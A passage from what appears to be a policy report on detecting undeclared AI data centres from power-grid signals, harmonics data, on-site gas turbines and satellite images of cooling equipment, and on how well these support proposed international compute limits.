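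A 15-minute meter averages out the swings in power. Recording them requires an instrument that samples the power many times a second, preferably on the site's own connection. A utility can easily install one. An outsider would have to detect the swings' effect on the voltage or frequency of the surrounding grid, which many other loads also affect.

### Why smoothing hides the rhythm

Generators, turbine shafts and long power lines have natural frequencies, and a load that repeats at one of those frequencies can make them oscillate more and more strongly. Choukse and colleagues cite a January 2019 incident in which a faulty power-plant unit in Florida caused swings of about 200 MW until its operators took it out of service. A large training job could cause bigger swings. Utilities therefore limit how quickly a customer's load may change, or how much it may vary at certain frequencies.

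Operators can meet these limits by making the GPUs do useless work during the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs extra matrix multiplications when activity drops, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200 also has a built-in power floor, which keeps a GPU's power from dropping below a chosen level. In a simulation based on the measured rack trace, a floor at 90% of the GPU's rated power added 10.5% to the total energy. The GPU's power can still vary by about 20% of its rating, so the floor alone cannot meet every utility's limits, such as a 10 MW range for a 100 MW job.

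Batteries or capacitors waste much less energy. They charge during the pauses and discharge while the GPUs calculate, so the draw from the grid is steadier. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes a rack power supply that acts as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and blocking fast ones. With *EasyRider*'s design, an instant 80% drop in power draw at the rack becomes a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds.

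The effect on the training rhythm is large. A simple low-pass filter reduces a wave of frequency $f$ to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}}$$

of its original size, where $\tau$ is the filter's response time. With a response time of 10 seconds, the 32 MW wave at 1 hertz would shrink to about 0.5 MW. A wave that repeated only every 20 seconds would shrink to about a third, or 10 MW. Slow swings are harder to remove because the batteries have to store more energy in each cycle.

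An operator may therefore erase the clearest sign of training without intending to hide anything. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a program that adds as much as 800 watts of extra work completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a large working cluster. This is better evidence than a simulation, although it comes from the people who built the program.

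Many sites probably don't draw power that smoothly yet. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, several of whom said that new data centres don't have enough batteries and similar equipment. Some batteries have worn out within months or even weeks. Krajacic and colleagues describe an "eco" mode in which electricity bypasses the uninterruptible power supply and flows straight to the computers, so the supply does nothing to soften the swings.

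Smoothing a site's power draw leaves its total consumption visible to the utility. Dummy calculations increase that total, and batteries add small losses. But a utility that sees a constant 100 MW can no longer tell from changes in the draw whether the site is training a model. Dummy calculations also make total consumption a less useful measure of computing, because some of the energy goes into calculations whose results aren't used.

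### Distorted power in people's homes

Grid voltage rises and falls in a smooth wave, 60 times a second in North America. The power supplies in computers and many household devices draw current in uneven pulses, which add faster waves at multiples of 60 hertz. Engineers call these waves harmonics and measure them together as total harmonic distortion:

$$\text{THD} = \frac{\sqrt{V_2^2+V_3^2+V_4^2+\dots}}{V_1}$$

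Here $V_1$ is the voltage at 60 hertz, $V_2$ is the voltage at 120 hertz, and so on. Harmonics are much faster than the swings from training, and they arise whether or not the chips work in step.

Whisker Labs sells Ting, a plug-in sensor that warns homeowners of electrical fire risks and also measures harmonics. In December 2024, Bloomberg reporters published an analysis of readings from about 770,000 of these sensors. *AI Needs So Much Power, It's Making Yours Worse*, a forum post by jemhouston, reproduces the analysis. For each month from February to October, the reporters had one figure per sensor, the highest harmonic distortion after excluding the worst 5% of readings. They used the locations of nearly 1,500 US data centres to calculate the distance from each sensor to the nearest 10 MW of working data-centre capacity.

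More than half of the sensors with distortion above 8%, a level that can damage equipment, were within 20 miles (32 km) of that much data centre capacity. Most of the sensors with the least distortion were at least 87 miles away. The pattern also appeared in rural areas, and the reporters found no similar link with large solar farms. In the average US county, 1.7% of sensors had at least one monthly reading above 8%. CleanTechnica's *Demand for Power at Data Centers is Disrupting Harmonics* (2024) reports a share four times higher in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres.

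The utilities dispute this. Commonwealth Edison, which serves Chicago, objects that sensors inside homes do not directly measure harmonics on the grid. It says its own equipment shows different results, but declined to give Bloomberg the data. Dominion Energy, which serves much of northern Virginia, says that 200 monitors on its system show distortion within industry standards. It adds that most new data centres have their own substations, which isolate them from the local lines that supply homes. An aerospace electrical engineer who replied to jemhouston's post similarly argues that household electronics cause most of the distortion measured in a home, and that long power lines filter out much of the high-frequency distortion from elsewhere.

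Bloomberg answers that bad readings usually appeared on several sensors in the same area, which suggests a problem outside any one home. But neighbours often share a transformer, so the source could still be on their street instead of several miles away.

Chicago gives a stronger reason for doubt. In the county around the city, 58% of sensors (more than 9,300 of about 16,000) had at least one monthly reading of 8% or more, compared with about 7% in Loudoun County, which had some 3,000 MW of data centres. If data centres were the main cause, Loudoun should have had the higher share. Bloomberg mentions that Chicago has long had other power-quality problems. A few unusual homes are unlikely to explain the high readings, because greater Chicago has about 51,000 sensors, according to CBS News.

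A better test would follow the same homes before and after a data centre opened nearby. Even if it confirmed the link, harmonics would be a poor way to find a site. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,200 square kilometres, and the distortion would not show whether the source was an AI site, a bitcoin mine or a factory full of motor drives. The method does at least work without the utility's help, but it requires people to plug in sensors.

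### Oscillations and sudden disconnections

Utilities have recorded individual data centres disturbing the grid. Engineers at Dominion traced an oscillation of 14.7 hertz to one data centre. A 2025 white paper on large loads from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes a data centre whose load fell from about 450 MW to 40 MW in 36 seconds. A utility can therefore detect such events, but in both cases the site was already its customer.

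Grid operators also have methods for tracing an oscillation to its source. One method, which Krajacic and colleagues cite, follows the flow of oscillation energy through the network. It requires synchronised instruments at many points, so it is mainly useful to the operators. A big AI campus may be easier to trace because its load is concentrated. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), which argues for designing data centres and grids together, describes campuses that place hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts of tightly synchronised load on a single substation.

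The largest recorded grid disturbance from data centres occurred when they disconnected from the grid. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230,000-volt line in northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., reports that data centres switched to their backup supplies in response to the brief disturbance. A first group of 2,970 MW left the grid, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 MW to leave. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. Events in July 2024 and February 2025 had each removed about 1,500 MW.

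People outside the utilities also recorded this event. Ting Labs, apparently Whisker Labs under a new name, had 1.4 million sensors running and measured a deep voltage drop in northern Virginia and Maryland, then a rise after the data centres disconnected. The grid's frequency also rose across the eastern half of the continent. The largest effects lasted about two minutes, and the frequency took close to ten minutes to recover. Ting Labs sells these data and has an interest in showing that they are useful, but the timing and general sequence match PJM's account.

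Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so an observer could measure it from any socket, even in a neighbouring country on the same network, but could not use it to locate a site. A single site also changes the frequency too little to detect. On the eastern US grid, a sudden imbalance of about 2,500 MW shifts it by very roughly 0.1 hertz. A 100 MW site switching off would shift it by about 0.004 hertz, and ordinary changes in supply and demand move it by several times as much throughout the day. Voltage measurements can indicate location, but only if there are sensors near the site.

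A utility might be able to identify a disguised data centre by how its load responds to line faults. When a line fails, a factory's motors may slow or trip, but a data centre with sensitive backup equipment can drop almost its whole load from the grid in a fraction of a second and keep working. A supposed metals plant that did this at every fault would look suspicious. Nobody appears to have tested this method, and it may not stay useful, because PJM wants data centres to stay connected during brief faults, and the settings that would keep them connected would also prevent the drop in load.

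### Gas turbines beside the building

Generating electricity on site (behind-the-meter generation) is an easy way to avoid power monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies asking data centres to supply their own electricity could make on-site generation look normal. Wasil and colleagues mention another way to evade monitoring, which is to put a data centre inside a power plant. But turbines burn fuel, and their exhaust is far hotter than anything in a data centre's cooling system.

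The best-known examples are at xAI's sites on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis. The company had applied for a permit for only 15, and the city's mayor said that only 15 were running, but a thermal image from April showed heat from 33 of the 35. In early 2026 the news organisation Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, and reported that more than a dozen were running without permits.

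These are among the most useful thermal observations of any computing site because they contradicted a specific public claim. An ordinary photograph could show how many turbines were present, but not how many were running. The thermal contrast was easy to recognise because exhaust leaves a simple gas turbine at around 500 °C and heats the metal of the stack by far more than the 10 or 20 K typical of a dry cooler.

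The number of hot turbines gives only an upper limit on the power they produce, because a turbine at half load also has a hot stack and some may run as reserves. The 35 turbines in Memphis had a combined capacity of about 420 MW, or 12 MW each, so 33 hot turbines could generate up to about 400 MW. An observer would need fuel supply data or repeated images to estimate the average output.

When a site generates its own electricity and has no grid meter to check, its fuel use can be a good substitute. A turbine that turns 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs about 286 MW of gas to produce 100 MW, or nearly 30,000 cubic metres an hour. The site then gives off 286 MW of heat, compared with 100 MW if it used grid power. A pipeline company would have a record of the gas deliveries, so a cooperative government could check them as easily as electricity bills.

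Exhaust also contains nitrogen dioxide, which satellites can measure. But their pixels are several kilometres wide, nearby traffic produces the same gas, and catalysts can remove most of it from a turbine's exhaust. Satellite measurements may therefore support other evidence about a large, isolated plant, but they cannot show how many turbines it has.

Operating without a grid connection does not preserve the training rhythm either, because the operator has even more reason to smooth the load. A small local power system is less able to absorb sudden changes than a national grid. One of Malik's sources says that turbines at Colossus cracked and that xAI installed batteries to reduce the strain on them.

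Other on-site power sources have different signs. Solar panels produce no exhaust, but supplying an average of 100 MW over a year would take around 500 MW of panels, about 10 square kilometres of land and very large batteries. Fuel cells produce less nitrogen dioxide than turbines, but they still need gas or hydrogen.

### What operators must report

Much of the pressure to collect data on large loads comes from concern about blackouts. Malik, citing a September report (presumably from 2025), writes that NERC examined more than 33 GW of working US data centres and found that about three-quarters of the computer models that represent them on the grid could not reproduce rapid changes in their power draw. Utilities may therefore know how much electricity a customer buys without knowing how its draw will change from one second to the next. In 2026 NERC issued a highest-level alert and required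 responses on these risks by 3 August.

Responding to an alert is a much weaker obligation than following a standard. In August 2026 NERC's reliability standards did not yet apply to "computational loads", its draft term for the power demand of servers, storage and network equipment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC on 16 July to write enforceable standards and submit the first set by 31 December 2026. PJM expects rules on staying connected during faults to follow in 2027. NERC will need to know which facilities the standards cover, so the standards could lead to something close to a national register of large computing sites. FERC is also considering reforms for connecting large loads to the interstate grid, in a proceeding that generally covers loads above 20 MW, according to Ting Labs.

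Some US states have gone further. Texas requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the state's utility regulator, and a 2025 law makes new customers with loads of at least 75 MW disclose details such as their backup generators. In early 2024 the EIA began a compulsory national survey of cryptocurrency miners, but the industry sued, and the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the responses. Its list of 137 sites therefore draws on other sources.

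European officials can use the EU's annual reports to check whether a site's consumption is out of proportion to its declared equipment, but yearly totals do not show whether its load fluctuated. All of these rules depend on operators describing their sites honestly, since an operator could report the correct megawatts but call a data centre a bitcoin mine. Rules meant to protect the grid may not require reports from a site with no grid connection, so a compute-monitoring regime would need to separately require operators to declare on-site generation and fuel.

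## Finding sites by their cooling equipment, and how small a site can be found

A data centre that generates its own electricity can avoid the utility's meter, but it still has to get rid of its heat, and most cooling equipment stands outdoors. Ordinary satellite photographs show that equipment whether or not it is running, and Epoch AI uses them to recognise AI data centres and estimate how much power their computers can draw. The method has worked fairly well at large sites that Epoch AI had already located, but there is much less evidence on whether it could find a site without a lead.

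### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of coolers, backup generators and a substation. The coolers are rectangular units with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof. The generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the building. The substation is normally a grey slab with boxes and cables on it, although in China it is often inside a building with only the cables showing. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a large building with only lorries and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

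Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooler requires pixels of about 30 cm, and the Federation gives prices for those images from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging an area the size of France once would cost about $8 million. A searcher could avoid most of that cost by looking for construction in the free images and buying sharper ones only for likely sites.

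Epoch AI's cooling model estimates how much heat each unit can remove from the type of cooler, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

and multiplies the result by peak PUE to get the power of the whole facility. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the coolers also have to remove. Suppose a site has 50 coolers of 2 MW each, a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2. The coolers can remove 100 MW, so the estimate is 91 MW of IT power and 109 MW in total.

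Epoch AI's worked example is a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers that have two 5.5-metre fans each. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

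$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 212\ \text{MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which is good evidence that the model can estimate the capacity of cooling towers, but not that it can estimate IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* listing gives 79 MW of IT power for each of the three buildings now working. The towers in the example could remove 2.7 times that much heat, a gap too large for power supplies and lighting to explain. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser chips, and Epoch AI may have had other evidence for the lower figure. If 79 MW is right, an analyst who relied on the formula alone would have estimated more than twice the true IT power.

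### How accurate the estimates are

A cooler's capacity depends on its operating conditions, and product specifications suggest that the real figure can be as much as double or as little as half of what the model predicts. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

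Those percentages probably make the model look more accurate than it would be at a new site, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. The largest error was bigger before that adjustment. The factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI gives for its IT power estimates in general is a safer guide.

Using several kinds of evidence narrows the range. For the Stargate site at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published capacity was 300 MW. That range includes the published figure, but it is too wide to be much use for enforcing a limit of, say, 350 MW.

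Estimates from cooling equipment also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* used satellite evidence of 350 MW of cooling to dispute xAI's claim about its second Memphis site. By August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave 946 MW of IT power for the same site. Both figures could have been right at the time, because builders install coolers in stages. Cooling capacity limits how much computing a site can sustain on the day of the photograph, so it is especially useful for checking claims that a site is already very large.

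### Coolers that mislead or do not show

An analyst who mistakes one type of cooler for another can badly misjudge a site's power. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Evaporation explains much of the difference. Fans of the same size can move similar amounts of air in both types of equipment, but each kilogram of air carries away more heat from a tower. On a 35 °C afternoon with 25% relative humidity, a kilogram of air that leaves a tower saturated at 30 °C carries away about 42 kilojoules, compared with only 15 for a kilogram that a dry coil warms by 15 K. Mistaking dry coolers for towers could therefore nearly triple the estimate. Epoch AI noticed its mistake because 1.5 GW was implausible, but an estimate of 50 MW for a 20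 MW site might not look wrong.

The standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) building has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. This is a serious gap because Amazon owns the second-largest site in Epoch AI's database. An analyst can still recognise these buildings by their shape, as Epoch AI did in Mississippi, and by their rows of backup generators.

Backup generators can also help estimate a site's power. US operators normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest sites. Many governments don't publish these permits.

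New cooling designs may cause more mistakes. The Tom's Hardware article *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia where liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, with no conventional central chiller plant. An analyst would need to know what outdoor equipment such a design uses before converting a fan count into megawatts.

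### Huawei's site at Horinger

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, that tested its method outside the United States. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article, reports that Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units and estimated a capacity of 286 MW for four densely cooled buildings, three of them operating. Epoch AI then compared this estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and of the backup generators (230 MW). TecnoAndroid's *Huawei, il data center di Horinger visto dallo spazio* gives the same figures. The three figures come from separate sets of equipment, so their rough agreement makes a Fairwater-sized error unlikely, although none of them is a meter reading.

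The photographs were much less useful for estimating computing capacity. Epoch AI used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing for the delay before installation, to conclude that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older Ascend 910B. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the three working buildings at 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. (That was 7% of the capacity Epoch AI listed in August for Colossus 2, which has grown since.) Horinger therefore uses about 21 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8 to 13 MW at the five largest sites. An analyst who assumed the usual 10 MW would have estimated 170,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

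Satellite images don't show how many racks are empty, so Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district. Multiplying 286 MW by 76% gives 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW of IT power projected for the four buildings in the listing. If Huawei's racks are fuller or emptier than the district average, the estimate will be wrong even if every fan count is right.

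Photographs did help show when each building started working. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. In June 2025, Epoch AI found these traces on some of Building 1's cooling towers and listed the building as operational, since it was also structurally complete. In March 2026, water vapour was visible above some of those towers but not above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May, Building 4's fans showed the same coloured traces, and cars were parked outside.

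These signs are stronger evidence of operation than the presence of coolers, though contractors also run fans during tests. They are probably easiest to see on the large fans of cooling towers. A site with small chiller fans and no plume might show none of these signs, and an analyst would then need a thermal image.

Cooling equipment also helped distinguish Horinger's AI buildings from the rest of the campus. Builders began clearing land in three zones at the same time, but only two zones later had enough cooling to suggest AI computing. Huawei had already announced the site, so the case tests how well analysts can measure a known site rather than whether they can find an unknown one.

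### The dispute over what photographs can show

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite imagery is of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, the type of chips and the power consumption are difficult to determine from an image. The Federation of American Scientists replied in 2026 that analysts can still use imagery to verify construction and visible equipment, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

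The Federation's main example is a 100 MW data centre that the company Khazna was building at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal supports were only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also points out that Khazna first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, then in April gave December 2026 for the initial phase alone.

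Epoch AI's results since 2024 weaken Heim and Pilz's objection about power, but only for capacity, because the results do not show how much electricity a site actually uses. The objection about chips still holds. Epoch AI needed sales data to estimate the chips at Horinger, and those data would be wrong for a country that bought chips secretly.

### How much of the world Epoch AI has found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's data-centre map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44%, across 86 sites. The December estimate of 46% is so uncertain that the map may have been missing from about a fifth to more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

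The rise shows that a small organisation can locate a lot of computing from public information in a year. Epoch AI usually starts with a lead and does not try to map every site, so the 46% figure does not measure how often satellite search succeeds. Epoch AI notes that sites below 100 MW are harder to find, and together they can use a significant amount of power.

Epoch AI has occasionally found sites by chance while examining images. While searching a business park in New Albany, Ohio, for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. The area was already known for data centres, so this is weak evidence of how a search of an unfamiliar region would go. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, because even very large ones may look too generic. It describes automated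 detection as mostly conceptual.

Software can already search a large territory for cooling towers. Utah's state mapping office, UGRC (2023), used a program called TowerScout to find them in aerial photographs. Public-health researchers had developed this kind of software because cooling towers can spread Legionnaires' disease. UGRC joined the photographs into small mosaics, ran the program on each and recorded the position of every tower it detected. Staff then reviewed the detections with a confidence score above 0.5.

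A similar search could give a compute-monitoring regime a list of candidate sites. The list would include towers on offices, hospitals and factories, and omit every data centre that uses dry coolers or air-cooled chillers. TowerScout would therefore be more useful for narrowing a search than for showing that a region contains no undeclared sites.

### Clymer's classifier

The most direct public test of automated detection used a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data centre above 10 MW in the available sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). At least one of the 0.5 MW sites was a small university cluster.

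The meaning of the perfect score depends heavily on how many larger data centres the sample contained, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not report. At the 95% confidence level, the program's true detection rate could still be as low as 74% if it found 10 out of 10, or about 90% if it found 30 out of 30. Four misses are also too few to show that detection fails below 10 MW, because a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

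The 10 MW boundary is also imprecise. The largest site the program missed had 3.2 MW, and the sample contained no sites between that and 10 MW, so the actual limit could be anywhere in that range. A program trained on more images, or given sharper ones, might find smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten also don't give the number of other buildings that the program wrongly identified as data centres. A program that labelled every large industrial building a data centre would also find all the sites above 10 MW. In a wide search, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false leads than real sites, so this test doesn't show whether the program would be practical for searching a country.

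### From 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten combined Clymer's results with information about cooling equipment to estimate how detection changes with a site's size. The table gives their assessment for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Expected cooling equipment | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes |
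| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with small outdoor condensers | No distinctive sign |

The argument for the 10 MW site is that an array of cooling towers would be unusual beside such a small building. The computers could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but large cooling towers normally serve much bigger ones. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

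A cooling tower would not be unique to compute sites. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, almost all of them below 18,500 square metres, and the three per cent of these with towers amount to well over 100,000 buildings. Most of those probably have only a small tower on the roof, so an analyst would need to judge the size and number of towers as well as their presence.

At 1 MW the mismatch disappears, because manufacturers' designs for data centres of this size use air-cooled chillers, and central chillers of some kind serve 19% of US commercial floor space. At 100 kW the coolers resemble the packaged air-conditioning units found at 43% of US commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can photograph these units in much finer detail than satellites can, but the extra detail does not show whether a unit is cooling AI chips.

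Koopmanschap and Barten's case for detection at 10 MW is weaker for sites without cooling towers. Many modern AI sites, including some of the largest, have none. Epoch AI identified the coolers at Abilene as air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. A 10 MW site would need about five such chillers or large dry coolers. These would look much like the equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten expect at 1 MW, but there would be more of them. Clymer's program may also have found dry-cooled sites, but their account does not separate its results by cooling type.

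The amount of cooling could still reveal a dry-cooled site. A 10 MW load in a 2,000-square-metre building is 5 kW per square metre, about 70 times the figure for an ordinary American office. An analyst could look for buildings with far more cooling, of any type, than their size would normally require. This would be harder if the owner put the same computers in a 20,000-square-metre factory, where the load would average 0.5 kW per square metre and the existing machinery might already need large coolers.

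Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge most of these uncertainties. They note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open-source analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. They are also less confident about sites whose owners try to hide them. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

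A 10 MW limit also corresponds to different amounts of computing at different sites. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, 10 MW supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents, while at Horinger's it supports fewer than 5,000.

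## What monitoring proposals assume, and how the signals combine

Most published plans for monitoring compute rely partly on satellites and electricity data to find undeclared sites. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance and five include power monitoring. None of the eight assesses how well these methods would work as sites get smaller, and some set limits far below 10 MW, the size at which detection from outside starts to become unreliable.

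### How much the proposals expect of heat and power

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues described infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because computing hardware gives off heat that is "difficult to mask". The total heat is difficult to mask, but the warm surfaces that a thermal satellite detects are easier to hide, and Wasil and colleagues accept that an owner could conceal the cooling.

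Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart include infrared satellites among the verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They expect that working data centres "may remain in a narrow temperature range throughout the day". They rate the method's feasibility as "High" and think states could have it ready in less than a year. However, they give the same rating to ordinary satellite photographs, which they consider unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. The rating therefore seems to reflect how easily a state could start using a method, not how accurate its results would be.

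Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give heat a smaller role. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND proposes six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors, such as power meters, attached to AI hardware
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
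- national intelligence work

The proposal includes satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, among 15 supplementary methods that it describes as too limited or too easy to evade to work alone. Images would mainly help inspectors choose suspect sites to visit. Power measurements belong to one of the proposal's six layers, but only as readings taken inside known data centres.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states can use satellites and intelligence work to learn the "broad shape" of one another's investments in computing and power, but they don't expect these methods to give reliable detail about what the chips are doing. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a verification regime would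 have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Limits far below what outsiders can find

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the lowest limit. Under this draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). To find existing chips, states would combine power monitoring with supply-chain records, whistleblowers, intelligence work and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspect sites.

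Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, so 16 would draw roughly 20 kW, about as much as 18 American homes. At the ratio used in earlier examples, their cooling equipment would have one square metre of surface 15 K warmer than its surroundings. That would warm a Landsat pixel by 0.0015 K, about a thirtieth of the sensor's noise, and a HotSat-2 pixel by a little over 1 K, still below that satellite's stated sensitivity. An outside observer could not enforce this limit by measuring heat or power.

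The limit is so low because a small number of chips can do a lot of computing if they run long enough. The table assumes that each H100 peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in training.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kW | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 hours | 1 month |
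| 10,000 | 10 MW | 42 minutes | 3 days |

A 1 MW site could therefore complete a banned training run in a month, and a search that found every site above 10 MW could still miss it.

Two other proposals from 2025 would limit how fast a site can compute. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10¹⁷ operations per second and ban anything above 10¹⁹. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, the licensing limits correspond to 100 and 1,000 H100s, or roughly 100 kW and 1 MW. The bans correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, or roughly 10 MW and 100 MW. Measuring heat and power from outside could help enforce Aguirre's ban, and perhaps Miotti's, but not either licensing limit. The bans would also become harder to enforce this way as chips become more efficient.

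### Assumptions that depend on the cooling

Scher and Thiergart's assumption of a narrow temperature range holds for some sites and fails for others. Suppose the outdoor air is 15 °C before dawn and 30 °C in the afternoon. If a dry cooler runs its fans at a constant speed under a steady load, its coils might stay about 15 K warmer than the air, so they would go from 30 to 45 °C. If the operator slows the fans at night to keep the water temperature steady, the coils could stay close to 45 °C all day. Only the second site would stay within the narrow range, although both do the same work. A cooling tower's temperature depends on humidity as well as air temperature, and a roof's depends mostly on sunlight.

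The assumption would be hard to check even where it holds. HotSat-2 provides at most two readings a day, and an analyst would need weeks of ECOSTRESS images, taken at varying hours, to build a daily pattern. An analyst could more practically check whether the equipment stays warmer than its surroundings on several nights.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that liquid cooling might make the newest AI sites distinctive. They doubt this would last, because some high-performance chips can still use air cooling and a determined state could probably hide the difference in equipment. Liquid cooling is also a poor basis for a test because a liquid-cooled server hall can be paired with almost any outdoor equipment. The table shows which types of site fit each main assumption.

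| Assumption | Sites that fit it best | Sites that fit it worst |
|---|---|---|
| A working site has warm surfaces | Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers | Discharge into water, cooling towers in dry summers, heat networks in winter |
| Temperatures hardly change over a day | Dry coolers that keep their water at a steady temperature | Dry coolers with constant fan speed, cooling towers |
| The building has an unusual amount of cooling equipment | Separate outdoor coolers or towers | Once-through cooling, outside air blown through the building |
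| The electrical load is flat | Liquid cooling without chillers | Chillers in hot weather, heat pumps with seasonal demand |
| Total electricity use shows how much computing equipment is running | Low, known cooling overhead | Unknown or seasonal overhead |

### One undeclared site among 5,000

Wasil and colleagues accept that no single method is foolproof, and propose combining several so that each covers the others' weaknesses. They call this a "Swiss cheese" model because the holes in several slices rarely line up. How much this helps depends on how rare undeclared sites are and whether the methods make the same mistakes.

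As an illustration, suppose a country has 5,000 candidate buildings and one of them is an undeclared AI site. As in the earlier search example, a test catches an undeclared site 95% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary buildings, here about 250. The chance that any one flagged building is the undeclared site is

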